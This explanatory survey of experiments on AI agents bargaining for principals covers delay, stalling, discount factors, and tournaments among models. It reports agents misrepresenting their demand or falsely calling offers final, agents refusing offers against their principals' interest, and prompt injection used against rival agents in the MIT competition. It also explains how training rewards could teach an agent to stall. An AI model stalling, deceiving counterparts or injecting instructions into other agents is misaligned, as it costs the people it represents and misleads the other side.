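The experiment included no δ above 0.9, so it did not test the jump to 0.99. Liang and Xu also left for future work the game in which both principals choose their agents' patience. Their results show that one principal can gain by changing its agent's patience, but not whether two principals would end up in the race described above.

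### Who pays for the wait

A principal that deliberately sets the discount factor δ has at least thought about what it loses by waiting. According to Liang and Xu, procurement systems such as Pactum's give agents contract terms, permitted ranges and fallback rules, but no discount factor. Unless its other instructions convey urgency, such an agent has no reason to prefer an early deal to a late one.

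The way a provider charges could make this worse. Suppose it charges 5 cents a message, and its agent sends ten more messages over ten rounds, earning the provider 50 cents. If the principal's gain starts at $20 and shrinks by 10% each round, the delay costs the principal about $13. A commission on the final saving would not solve the problem, because the provider would earn more from a slightly better price however late it came. The commission would have to shrink with delay at the same rate as the principal's gain.

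An agent may also know about a deadline and still fail to act on it. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents negotiated a job offer with a limit of four, five or six minutes. Each message used up time at a speaking pace of 150 words a minute. When the agents learned only the total time at the start, GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4% of negotiations. When each message also came with the time remaining, it reached a deal in 32%. The offers were about equally generous, but agents accepted them much more often when they were told the time remaining.

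The same model closed 98% to 100% of deals when the limit was set in turns (five to nine) rather than minutes. An average message took about 37 seconds, so even the four-minute limit allowed about six messages. That was evidently enough to reach a deal, but the agents did not adjust to the clock. This could look just like stalling to the other side. Repeating the original deadline did not consistently help, and telling agents to track time themselves helped some models and hurt others.

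Misalignment can also make an agent settle too readily. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) argues that training agents as general-purpose assistants can lead them to reveal information too early and agree to terms that are bad for their principals. Telling such an agent to hurry could make the problem worse.

An agent, such as a division manager bargaining for a firm, sometimes knows more than its principal about what a deal would cost. In *Delegated Bargaining*, Kosterina (2021) finds that using a better-informed but biased agent can lead to either immediate agreement or inefficient delay. If the principal is less eager to agree than the agent when costs are highest, the Coase conjecture fails in every equilibrium, so frequent offers no longer guarantee the outcome it predicts.

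### How principals' differences reach their agents

Even people with the same goal write different instructions. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked participants to write a "strategic playbook" for agents negotiating the price of a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. Each participant wrote instructions for both roles, could test them in simulations, and earned a bonus based on the average surplus their agents won.

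When AI agents bargain for people, the outcome can depend on who wrote their instructions, not on the model alone. According to Bronevetsky's notes on Imas's talk *Agentic Interactions* (2026), outcomes between agents varied at least as much as when people negotiated directly. When the researchers paired agents with different opponents, the identity of the person who wrote an agent's instructions could predict 73% of the variation. The text of the instructions explained 63%, and the writer's measured characteristics, such as demographics and negotiating experience, explained about 17%. These figures overlap because a person's characteristics affect what they write.

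The agents did not know their principals' gender or personality, but both traits helped predict the results. The gender gap was the reverse of the one in human negotiations, so the agents did not simply copy how their principals would have bargained. *Agentic Interactions* attributes part of the variation to "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's goal effectively. Changing the model made little difference, whereas in Anthropic's Project Deal more capable agents got better prices.

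The bonus depended on price and not on how quickly the agents agreed, so participants had little reason to ask for a fast deal. The experiment also steered them away from the kind of instruction Schelling had in mind. According to Bronevetsky's notes, its examples of bad prompts set strict limits, such as a minimum or maximum price, while its examples of good prompts described a strategy and overall goals.

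## Do AI agents take longer to agree than theory says they should?

In the experiment by Liang and Xu, the largest direct test so far, AI agents took more than twice as long to agree as the equilibrium predicts. The agents spent some of the extra rounds finding better contracts, but much of the delay came from haggling over price, and some of it probably came from error.

### The game and its equilibrium

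The buyer is a retailer that resells each unit for $60, and a unit costs the seller $30 to make. The two agents negotiate a quantity and a total payment. The retailer's customers are equally likely to want about 80 units or about 40, and only the retailer knows which. An extra unit is worth ordering if the retailer has at least an even chance of selling it, so the best order is 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. The expected surplus is about $2,160 from the larger order and about $960 from the smaller one.

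The agents took turns making offers, could attach a message to each one, and had at most ten rounds. If they reached no deal, both got nothing. Each agent knew both discount factors. In a quarter of the negotiations both were 0.9, and in the rest one side was less patient, with a discount factor of 0.7 or 0.4. The prompts contained the payoff formulas but not the equilibrium strategy. The main results come from 2,160 of the 9,840 negotiations, in which each model bargained with a copy of itself.

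In equilibrium, a buyer that opens asks for a quantity that suits its demand. The request reveals that demand, and the seller accepts. A very impatient buyer with low demand orders slightly less than 40 units, so that a high-demand buyer gains nothing by copying it. If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts, while a low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts. Agreement takes 1 round when the buyer opens, 1.5 on average when the seller opens, and 1.25 overall. Liang and Xu derived the equilibrium for buyer-first games themselves and did not show that it is the only one, so slower equilibria may exist.

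| | AI agents | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average rounds to agreement | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Undiscounted efficiency | 95.4% | 100% |
| Discounted efficiency | 66.2% | 96.4% |

### What the delay costs

Suppose both discount factors are 0.9, and the agents agree on the best contract with a high-demand buyer in the third round. The $2,160 surplus is then worth 0.9² × $2,160, or about $1,750. If the buyer's discount factor is 0.4 instead and the two split the surplus evenly, the buyer's half is worth $173 and the seller's half $875, so delay has wiped out more than half of the surplus.

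The agents were good at finding worthwhile contracts but slow to agree to them. Delay accounts for about 29 of the 34 percentage points of surplus that they lost. They lost another 2.9 points to poorly chosen quantities, 1.1 to failed negotiations, and 0.6 to contracts that lost money for one side.

Liang and Xu call discounted efficiency a "stress test" because it shows what happens if delay is expensive, not what delay costs any real firm. They chose the discount factors themselves, because the equilibrium needs them to predict how the two sides would split the surplus. If a firm loses 10% of a deal's value per day and each round takes 30 seconds, two extra rounds cost it less than 0.01% of that value. If each round has to wait a day for a manager's approval, two extra rounds cost 19%.

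### Were the agents searching for better terms?

Liang and Xu's main evidence for search is that, on average, the three strongest models took longer to agree than the three weakest and realised more of the surplus before discounting. But the individual models fit this pattern poorly. The table shows five of the nine models.

| Model | Capability group | Rounds | Undiscounted efficiency | Discounted efficiency |
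|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Weakest | 2.45 | 98.7% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Strongest | 2.68 | 98.2% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | Middle | 2.43 | 94.0% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Middle | 3.26 | 96.1% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | Strongest | 3.75 | 98.7% | 50.8% |

Qwen3-Max took 1.3 rounds longer than Gemini 2.5 Flash to reach contracts that were no better. GPT-4o-mini took 3.40 rounds and realised only 84.6% of the surplus. Across all nine models, the correlation between rounds and undiscounted efficiency is only about 0.06, so how long a model takes barely predicts how good its contracts are. A tenth model, the small Qwen3-14B, took 4.28 rounds, longer than either of the larger models in its family.

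Sellers that made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, close to the average of the two possible demands. In equilibrium, they would have made an offer designed to separate high-demand buyers from low-demand ones. An order of 60.5 units realises about 84% of the possible surplus with a high-demand buyer and about 60% with a low-demand one. At a discount factor of 0.9, one more round would therefore have been worth the delay if it led to the right quantity, whichever type the buyer was.

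Buyers' opening offers were much closer to the right quantity than sellers' were. Buyers with high demand opened by asking for 77.8 units on average, and those with low demand asked for 41.6. Orders of exactly those sizes would realise more than 99% of the surplus, although some individual offers were presumably further off. If the agents had needed the extra rounds mainly to find the right quantity, they should have agreed much sooner when the buyer opened. But they took 2.97 rounds when the buyer opened and 2.99 when the seller did. Liang and Xu conclude that averaged opening offers cannot explain the whole delay, and they attribute the delay in buyer-first games to haggling over price.

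### Were they stalling?

Stalling would look like haggling over price, and the clearest sign that it might earn an agent more comes from negotiations between GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini. Agreement took 0.43 rounds longer when GPT-5.2 was the seller than when GPT-5-mini was, and the seller earned $931 instead of $680. Liang and Xu interpret this as the stronger model holding out for a better price.

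However, swapping the roles changes both the buyer and the seller. Each model also bargained with itself, which makes it possible to compare the two sellers facing the same buyer. The table shows profits before discounting.

| Seller | Buyer | Rounds | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 2.46 | $931 | $562 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 2.43 | $777 | $655 |
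| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 2.68 | $926 | $607 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 2.03 | $680 | $824 |

As a seller facing a GPT-5-mini buyer, GPT-5.2 earned $154 more than GPT-5-mini did and took almost exactly as long, so the extra money must have come from better offers or firmer arguments. Against a GPT-5.2 buyer, it earned $247 more and took 0.65 rounds longer. Holding out may have helped there, and at a discount factor of 0.9 the extra time would have cost the seller only about 7% of its profit.

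Negotiations between different companies' strongest models involved both search and haggling over price. When Gemini 3 Pro sold to Qwen3-Max, agreement took 4.70 rounds and undiscounted efficiency was 99.0%. With the roles reversed, agreement took 2.35 rounds and efficiency was 94.0%. The slower negotiations produced better contracts, but they also gave the seller more ($587 against $315). Once Liang and Xu discounted for delay, the slower negotiations were much worse for the two sides together, with an efficiency of 51.8% against 71.3%.

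Liang and Xu also ran a variant in which they told sellers that the chance of a high-demand buyer was 30%, 50% or 70%. Negotiations took 2.61 rounds at 30% and 2.86 at 70%, while the buyers' share of the surplus fell from 44% to 37%. A seller that expects a high-demand buyer has more reason to hold out for a high price, so this result fits stalling better than a search for the right quantity.

A buyer with high demand also has a reason to mislead, because a seller that thinks demand is low will accept less. Another language model classified the buyers' messages and private reasoning, and found high-demand buyers posing as low-demand ones in 13.8% of their turns. In theory, impatient buyers should do this more often, but the most impatient buyers did it least (9.2%), so they were not following the equilibrium strategy. The classifier found agents calling an offer final while privately planning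 to continue in only 0.7% of turns, though an agent can stall without making such a claim.

The prompts may also have caused some refusals. Both agents read that "the proposer gets a larger share of surplus than the responder", and an agent that rejects an offer becomes the next proposer. An agent that believed this sentence could keep rejecting offers just to become the proposer. But buyers gained little from proposing first, getting 54.1% of the surplus when they did and 52.8% when they did not. None of the variants tested whether agents would settle sooner without this sentence.

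The stronger models' better contracts and GPT-5.2's higher profits cannot show why an agent refused a particular offer. Finding out would require a test in which price is the only term under negotiation and the agent knows that no better offer is coming.

### What made the agents faster or slower

The variant without discounting comes closest to such a test. Without discount factors in the prompts, agents took 4.02 rounds instead of 3.39, and the share of negotiations that ended in the first round fell from 8.5% to 4.3%. If agents were using the extra time to search, they should have found better contracts. The weakest group had plenty of room to improve, unlike the strongest models. Removing discounting made its negotiations 0.8 rounds longer, but its efficiency, measured before any discount, only went from 89.1% to 89.8%, a difference well within chance.

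The buyers' share did not change significantly either. This could be because two copies of the same model both held out longer for a better price and their efforts canceled out. It could also be because the agents had no particular plan and were under less pressure to finish.

Agents took longer to agree when they could exchange only numbers, needing 3.15 rounds instead of 2.98. They also reached a deal less often (96.4% of negotiations instead of 98.9%) and realised less of the surplus before discounting (92.8% instead of 95.4%). The effect varied a lot between models. Without conversation, GPT-5-mini went from 2.43 rounds to 3.63, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 3.31. Small talk and persuasion therefore don't explain why agents are slow, and messages seem to help some models.

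More reasoning did shorten the negotiations. Liang and Xu ran GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Rounds | Undiscounted efficiency | Discounted efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.95 | 97.2% | 70.7% |
| Medium | 2.68 | 98.2% | 76.9% |
| High | 2.53 | 97.7% | 78.5% |

The improvement from medium to high effort could be chance, but the improvement over low effort is clear. Undiscounted efficiency and the split between buyer and seller did not change significantly. GPT-5.2 apparently worked out in private some of what it would otherwise have learned from rejected offers. Some of the delay at low effort was probably miscalculation, since there is no obvious reason more thought would reduce delay that came entirely from a deliberate and profitable strategy of holding out.

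In this experiment, stronger models took longer to agree on average, but the same model agreed sooner when it reasoned more. The results therefore do not make clear whether the newer models that OpenAI, Google and Alibaba have since released would be faster or slower.

### Dividing a fixed sum

Agents have even less to search for when they only have to divide a sum of money. *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), a larger benchmark, includes about 33,700 such games, modelled on Rubinstein's. Two players took turns proposing how to split $100, $10,000 or $1 million, with discount factors between 0.8 and 1. The game had 384 versions, which also varied in whether the players knew each other's discount factors, could send messages, or knew that the game would end after 12 rounds. The 13 models date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are older than most of those Liang and Xu used.

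The benchmark measures discounted efficiency, which should be 100% in Rubinstein's game because both players know both discount factors and agree at once. Efficiency was about 1 to 3 percentage points lower when the players knew how patient their opponent was. One would expect it to be higher, since private information is the usual explanation for delay. Telling the players that the game would last at most 12 rounds reduced efficiency by about 3 points compared with leaving the end unknown. Allowing messages raised it by up to 2 points, which is consistent with what Liang and Xu found when they removed conversation.

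These differences do not directly measure how many rounds the players took. Efficiency in *GLEE* also falls when the players never agree, and a late deal scores lower if the less patient player gets most of the money. Still, the result on information suggests that even without private information, models can fail at a game that rational players would finish in one round.

No model in *GLEE* was best in all respects, and each model's results depended heavily on its opponent. Shapira and colleagues also had 3,405 people play against the models. Depending on the game and the role, people did either better or worse than every model.

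### People against AI

People may settle a supply contract faster than AI agents do. According to Liang and Xu, a 2021 experiment by Andrew Davis and Kyle Hyndman found high agreement rates and limited delay among people who bargained in a supply chain with private information. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) provides a closer comparison. In this laboratory experiment, people played the same alternating-offer game against each other or against OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

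Two players divided 100 points in at most three stages. Player 1 proposed in the first and third stages, and player 2 in the second. Each stage of delay multiplied player 1's payoff by 0.6 and player 2's by 0.4. In the third stage, player 1 can keep practically all 100 points, which are worth 60 to player 1 in the second stage. Player 2 must therefore offer 60 in the second stage and keep 40, which is worth 16 to player 2 in the first. In equilibrium, player 1 opens by offering 16 and player 2 accepts immediately.

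The 78 participants were split evenly into three groups, and each person played ten rounds of the game. One group played against other people and two against the AI. In one of the AI groups, the points the AI won could determine another participant's payment, as they would if the AI were bargaining for someone. The averages in the table count a game without a deal as reaching a fourth stage.

| Opponent | Deal in first stage | No deal | Average stage reached | Opening offers people rejected |
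|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 88.5% | 8.5% | 1.31 | 11.5% |
| AI | 85.4% | 1.9% | 1.22 | 13.8% |
| AI whose earnings could go to a person | 90.8% | 0% | 1.10 | 2.3% |

People did not agree significantly faster with each other than with the AI. They agreed faster with the AI when its earnings could go to a person, mainly because they rejected fewer of its offers. Fu and colleagues suggest this was because rejecting a low offer could then cost another participant money, not just punish a machine.

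All three groups were much quicker than Liang and Xu's agents, which settled only 8.5% of negotiations in the first round when both discount factors were 0.9. The games differ in too many ways to say which difference matters most. Fu and colleagues' players had no private information, had only one thing to divide and lost much more by waiting. The AI also opened with an offer that most people would take, giving 40 points in 253 of 260 games when the equilibrium offer was 16. So AI agents are not slow in every bargaining game, even when they depart from the equilibrium.

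The AI's refusals are the best evidence that some delay is neither search nor profitable stalling. It rejected 41 of the 260 opening offers that people made, or about 16%. In 40 of those 41 cases, it then made a counteroffer that would have left it worse off than the offer it refused, even if the person accepted. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 refused an offer of 30 points in 38% of attempts. When it refused, it usually proposed to give the other player 60 points and keep 40, but the delay would reduce its 40 points to 16.

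An offer of 60 is the equilibrium offer for the second stage. The AI seems to have found the right counteroffer without checking whether it should make one at all. Fu and colleagues used the model's default settings and did not ask for extra reasoning, so a model that reasoned for longer might have caught the mistake.

People made similar refusals. When the AI's earnings went to nobody, people rejected 18 of its opening offers, all worth more to them than their own counteroffers would have brought. The same was true of 11 of the 15 opening offers they rejected from other people. Economists usually explain this by saying that people will give up money to punish unfairness. That explanation less clearly fits GPT-5.4, which talked mostly about strategy and seldom mentioned fairness when the researchers asked it to justify its own opening offers.

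People also start lower when they face an AI. Their average opening offer was 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to the AI, and the offer to the AI did not rise significantly when its earnings could go to someone else. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) found a larger gap in a different game, where at least two of three players had to agree on how to divide 12 points. All 2,234 participants were human, but the researchers labelled some of them as AI. When people faced one opponent with each label, they initially offered the "AI" about 0.8 points less than the "human" on average. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less, and the gap was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human. The study did not measure delay, but a lower opening offer gives an agent more reason to refuse.

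## Does holding out pay in experiments and markets with AI agents?

An agent that refuses an acceptable offer may get a better one later, but it may also wait a long time or lose the deal. Stalling is worthwhile only if the better terms make up for the delay and the risk of losing the deal.

Suppose a seller's agent in the $60/$100 sale settles readily, gaining $20 in 95% of its negotiations and nothing in the rest, for an average of $19. A tougher agent gains $25 whenever it makes a deal. The table shows how often the tougher agent must make a deal to earn the same average if the seller loses 10% a round by waiting.

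| Extra rounds the tougher agent takes | What its $25 is worth | Deals needed to match the softer agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | $25.00 | 76% |
| One | $22.50 | 84% |
| Two | $20.25 | 94% |
| Three | $18.23 | More than 100% |

With one extra round and deals in 84% of negotiations, the seller breaks even. If the buyer also loses 10% a round, its average gain falls from $19.00 to $11.40. If the tougher agent had made deals slightly more often, the seller would have come out ahead, but the two sides together would still have lost more than $7. A study could therefore find that toughness benefits the principal who uses it even when it reduces the two sides' combined gain.

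### Friendly agents make more deals

For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues held a competition at MIT to find out which instructions work best for negotiating agents. They invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts, and had every agent bargain with every other. The first version of the paper reported about 120,000 negotiations, and a later one reports 180,098. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, now old OpenAI model, so differences between them came from their instructions.

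The final round had three scenarios. In one, the agents haggled only over the price of a chair. In the other two, a lease and a job offer, they had to settle several issues, so both sides could gain if each conceded what mattered less to it. The researchers had another model score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and attention to the other side's needs.

Warm agents reached agreement significantly more often, both over the chair and in the negotiations with several issues. When they agreed, they got worse terms than colder agents. In the lease and job negotiations, the extra deals more than made up for this, and warm agents earned more points overall. They and their counterparts also created more value together, but only because they agreed more often. Warmth had no significant effect on the value created in negotiations that ended in a deal.

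Dominant agents, by contrast, claimed more of the value in the deals they made, but their conversations were longer, and longer conversations were more likely to end in impasse. Walsh, in an article for MIT's business school, similarly reports that aggressive agents sometimes won strong terms but were more likely to reach an impasse.

The competition measured efficiency by the number of turns an agent needed to reach agreement. Impasses affected two other measures, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal and the average points across all negotiations. But points did not shrink as a conversation went on, so a dominant agent's principal lost points when negotiations failed but not when they ran long. Toughness would have looked worse if delay had reduced the points.

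These results are correlations across prompts, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have prepared their agents better in other ways. Warmth is also different from softness, since an agent can be friendly while insisting on its price. Some of the tactics that worked had nothing to do with patience, such as prompt injection, which means slipping text into a message to make the other agent ignore its instructions.

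### Ambitious offers from agents that never stall

Aggressive bargainers did best in the experiment reported in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. Crystal Qian, Kehang Zhu and colleagues had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then had AI agents play the same games. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. Players took turns proposing trades, three each, and the other two could accept or reject each proposal.

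Besides two language models, the researchers tested "Bayesian" agents, programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent lists the values the other players might have and assigns a probability to each. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, which is the chance that someone accepts multiplied by what the agent would then earn. After each acceptance or rejection, it crosses off the values the reply rules out.

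A simplified example shows why this leads to many rejections. Suppose an agent wants to sell a chip that is worth 20 cents to it, and each of the two other players is equally likely to value the chip at anything from 10 cents to $1. If the agent asks for 40 cents, at least one of them will accept 89% of the time, and its expected gain is 18 cents. If it asks for 65 cents, the chance drops to 63% but the expected gain rises to 28 cents. An agent that calculates correctly will therefore prefer the higher price, even though it expects to be refused more than a third of the time.

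Other players often rejected the Bayesian agents' proposals, but groups of these agents still realised 74% to 80% of the highest possible surplus. People and GPT-4o realised 54% to 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 42% to 45%. GPT-4o conceded so readily that it sometimes proposed trades that left it worse off.

Aggression did so well here partly because a rejected proposal used up only one of nine turns and left everyone's chips intact, whereas an agent that pushed too hard in the MIT negotiations could lose the whole deal. The Bayesian agents also gained information from each rejection, and none of them penalized an opponent for earlier aggressive proposals.

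The Bayesian agents were demanding only when they made proposals. When they received one, they accepted any trade that left them better off, however lopsided. Two dominant negotiators may each refuse what the other proposes, but a Bayesian agent never holds out for a better offer. The experiment therefore supports asking for a lot, but provides little evidence on whether refusing a reasonable offer helps.

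The percentages also compare the total earnings of groups of three, each made up of only one kind of player. A higher total means that the Bayesian agents found better trades. Qian and colleagues did not test whether a Bayesian agent would have taken money from a GPT-4o agent or a person.

### The tournament among five models

On 5 December 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* reported new evidence from Yale on which AI system comes out ahead when two agents bargain. The article doesn't name the paper or the five models, but its description fits *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), an April paper with mostly Yale authors, five models and exactly 15,000 negotiations.

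In that tournament, each model bargained as buyer and as seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 listings from Craigslist and Amazon. Neither side knew the other's reservation value. In 400 of the listings a deal could benefit both sides, and in the other 200 the seller's cost was higher than the item's value to the buyer. The seller posted a price, the buyer replied, and they took turns for up to ten rounds. Every model received the same advice, which included opening aggressively and making smaller concessions as the talks went on.

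The table covers the 400 listings where both sides could gain. "Share" is the part of the surplus that the model won when it made a deal.

| Model | Share as buyer | Deals as buyer | Share as seller | Deals as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

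OpenAI's o3 won the largest share as both buyer and seller, and made the most deals. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than any other model. Each round it closed 47% of the gap between its last offer and the most it could pay, while Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 67%. Flash had the shortest talks, the smallest share and the fewest deals. It may have missed deals because a buyer who concedes this fast soon has nothing left to offer, and may walk away before the seller has lowered its price.

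As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the other models asked for roughly double. It then conceded faster than any of them, giving up 55% of the remaining distance to its cost each round. With a cost of $60, a seller who followed these averages would ask $182, then $115, then $85. A seller who opened at $120 and conceded at Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 43% would next ask $94, then $79. The first seller would still be asking for more in the third round, despite conceding faster.

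Of the sellers in the tournament, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to simply holding out. It conceded the most slowly and made the fewest sales. Its deal rate was about 3.5 percentage points lower than GPT-4.1's, but its share of the surplus in completed deals was about 15 points higher. If failed negotiations count as zero, Gemini 2.5 Pro won an average of 67% of the surplus and GPT-4.1 won 55%, so holding out was worth the lost sales. But o3, which opened with a high price and conceded quickly, won 74%.

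Two tough agents also usually reached a deal. As a buyer, o3 made deals in 98% of its negotiations, averaged over five opponents including itself, so two copies of o3 must have agreed at least about 90% of the time. As a seller, o3 kept 68% of the surplus against a copy of itself and 88% against Flash, so toughness gained a seller more when the buyer gave way easily.

These comparisons involve only five models, all from 2025, which differ in much more than how firmly they bargain. Bergemann and colleagues did not vary how quickly any one model conceded, so they cannot tell how much of o3's success came from its pricing pattern and how much from judging its opponents better.

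Some of o3's gains also came from sales that lost the seller money. In the 200 listings where no deal made sense, it persuaded sellers to accept less than cost 5% of the time. GPT-4.1 gave in this way in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3. Suppose a part costs $70 to make and is worth $60 to the buyer. If the seller gives in at $55, the buyer's persistence earns its principal $5, but the seller loses $15, so the two sides together are $10 worse off.

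Delay carried no penalty in this tournament. As a buyer, o3 took 6.5 rounds on average and Flash took 5.7. If each round had reduced the gain by 10%, the extra time would have lowered o3's winnings by about 8%, far too little to change the ranking. But a deal made after 6.5 rounds would have kept only about 56% of its value. The tournament shows that a principal is better off with a firmer agent than Flash, but it doesn't measure what both sides might lose from the bargaining itself. In Liang and Xu's experiment, which did penalize waiting, delay caused most of the losses, and GPT-5.2's higher profits as a seller sometimes came with longer talks.

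### A tough instruction or a stronger model?

Principals can try to make an agent bargain harder by telling it to. Anthropic tested this with real belongings in December 2025, in the market mentioned earlier. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each got $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's Slack without checking back with anyone.

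In the run that decided who got what, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic ran the market three more times for comparison. In two of the four runs, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

Some participants asked for a friendly agent, and others wanted theirs to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". The aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the remaining difference was not significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less.

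Adjusting for asking prices makes sense if aggressive sellers happened to own better things. But if they asked for more because they were aggressive, the adjustment removes part of the effect Anthropic was looking for. The Yale tournament suggests that a high opening price can account for much of the effect of toughness. Nobody assigned the instructions at random. With 69 people and a median price of $12, Anthropic could easily have missed an effect of a dollar or so.

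The choice of model had a clearer effect. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Both differences are sizeable against an average price of about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each, so they did not get better prices by making fewer deals. Opus sold one lab-grown ruby for $65 after asking for $60 and attracting several bidders, while Haiku asked for $40 and accepted $35 after a buyer negotiated.

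An agent in this market could also find another buyer if a negotiation failed, so failure mattered less than in the two-sided games. The participants were colleagues trading things they wanted to get rid of, which probably made hard bargaining less rewarding than it would be between companies.

The people who lost out did not notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals by Opus and Haiku agents almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. A principal whose agent gives too much away may therefore see no reason to replace it.

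Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), a more controlled sequel, had the same result. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and sent an agent to trade it for one they would enjoy. Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did. But the trades fell short of the best possible outcome mostly because the agents knew too little about their principals' tastes. After a five-minute chat, an agent and its principal agreed on which of two books was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent with such a rough idea of what its principal wants may hold out for the wrong book.

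These findings seem to conflict with the MIT competition, where all the agents used the same model and the differences in results came from the instructions alone. They also differ from *Agentic Interactions*, where the instructions mattered more than the model. The effort people put into the instructions may explain much of the difference. Participants in the MIT competition had five days to test and rewrite their final prompts, and those in *Agentic Interactions* wrote a whole strategy. In Project Deal, people mentioned a preferred style in a short interview, and a request to be tough doesn't tell an agent what to ask for, when to concede or when to leave.

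### Deals that come too soon

A principal who worries about delay could tell an agent to accept the first tolerable offer. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives an example of what can go wrong. A buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually sells for $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount and bought it for $900, which was $400 more than the buyer had planned to spend. Refusing would have been right even if no better offer ever came. In the same study, weaker seller agents made up to 14% less profit than sellers in negotiations between equally capable agents.

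Giving in early can also prevent later trades. One player in the chip game swapped nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. A turn later, another player offered a ten-for-ten swap worth $2.00, but the first player no longer had enough red chips to accept. Qian and colleagues found that language-model agents often missed later trades in this way because they committed chips early. But the Bayesian agents also accepted every gain immediately and still realised the most surplus, so quick acceptance was probably a smaller problem in this game than poor proposals.

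The cost is larger for a seller with several possible customers. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) studies a seller that negotiates with many buyers at once, each through a separate channel. It finds that general-purpose models tend to make poor concessions when they should be looking for the buyer with the highest value, and attributes this to training that rewards politeness and cooperation.

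Suppose the seller of the $60 part has one buyer who would pay at most $70 and another who would pay up to $100. If the seller's agent settles with the first at $65, the seller gains $5 at once. If the agent takes two more rounds to find the second buyer and sells at $80, the $20 gain is worth $16.20 after a 10% loss each round. The delay also increases the combined gain of buyer and seller, because the part goes to someone who values it more. A principal who judged the agent only by speed would prefer the $65 sale.

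Capable models also get less than they could in ordinary two-party haggling. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a mid-sized model trained to bargain as a buyer. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, it won more than twice the share of the surplus that the strongest untrained buyer, GPT-5.4 itself, did.

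## When does training teach an agent to stall?

A model can learn to stall without anyone asking it to. Negotiators are usually trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model negotiates many times, receives a numerical reward for each result, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. It will learn to stall if refusing good offers raises its reward, which depends on what the reward measures and how the training opponents react to a refusal.

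### The waiting condition

Suppose an agent can accept a deal that gives its principal a gain of x. If it waits a round, the offer improves by g with probability h and otherwise stays the same. Waiting is worth δ(x + hg) now, so it pays if

hg > x(1 − δ)/δ

The left side is the average improvement, and the right side is the improvement needed to make up for the delay. If x is $40, g is $10 and h is 0.2, the average improvement is $2. An agent with δ = 0.9 would need more than $4.44 to justify waiting, so it accepts, while an agent with δ = 0.99 needs only about $0.40, so it waits.

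The larger an agent's gain, the more it loses by waiting. If the chance of improvement stayed the same every round, the agent with δ = 0.9 would stop waiting once its gain reached $18, and the agent with δ = 0.99 once it reached $198. Most opponents would run out of concessions long before that.

A reward that counts price but not time has the same effect as setting δ to 1. The right side is then zero, so any chance of a better offer makes waiting worthwhile until the last round, when another refusal would mean no deal. With ten rounds and an average improvement of $2 per refusal, nine refusals raise the expected gain from $40 to $58, a 45% increase in the agent's reward. If the principal actually loses 10% a round, that $58 is worth only about $22 to it, 44% less than the $40 it could have had in the first round.

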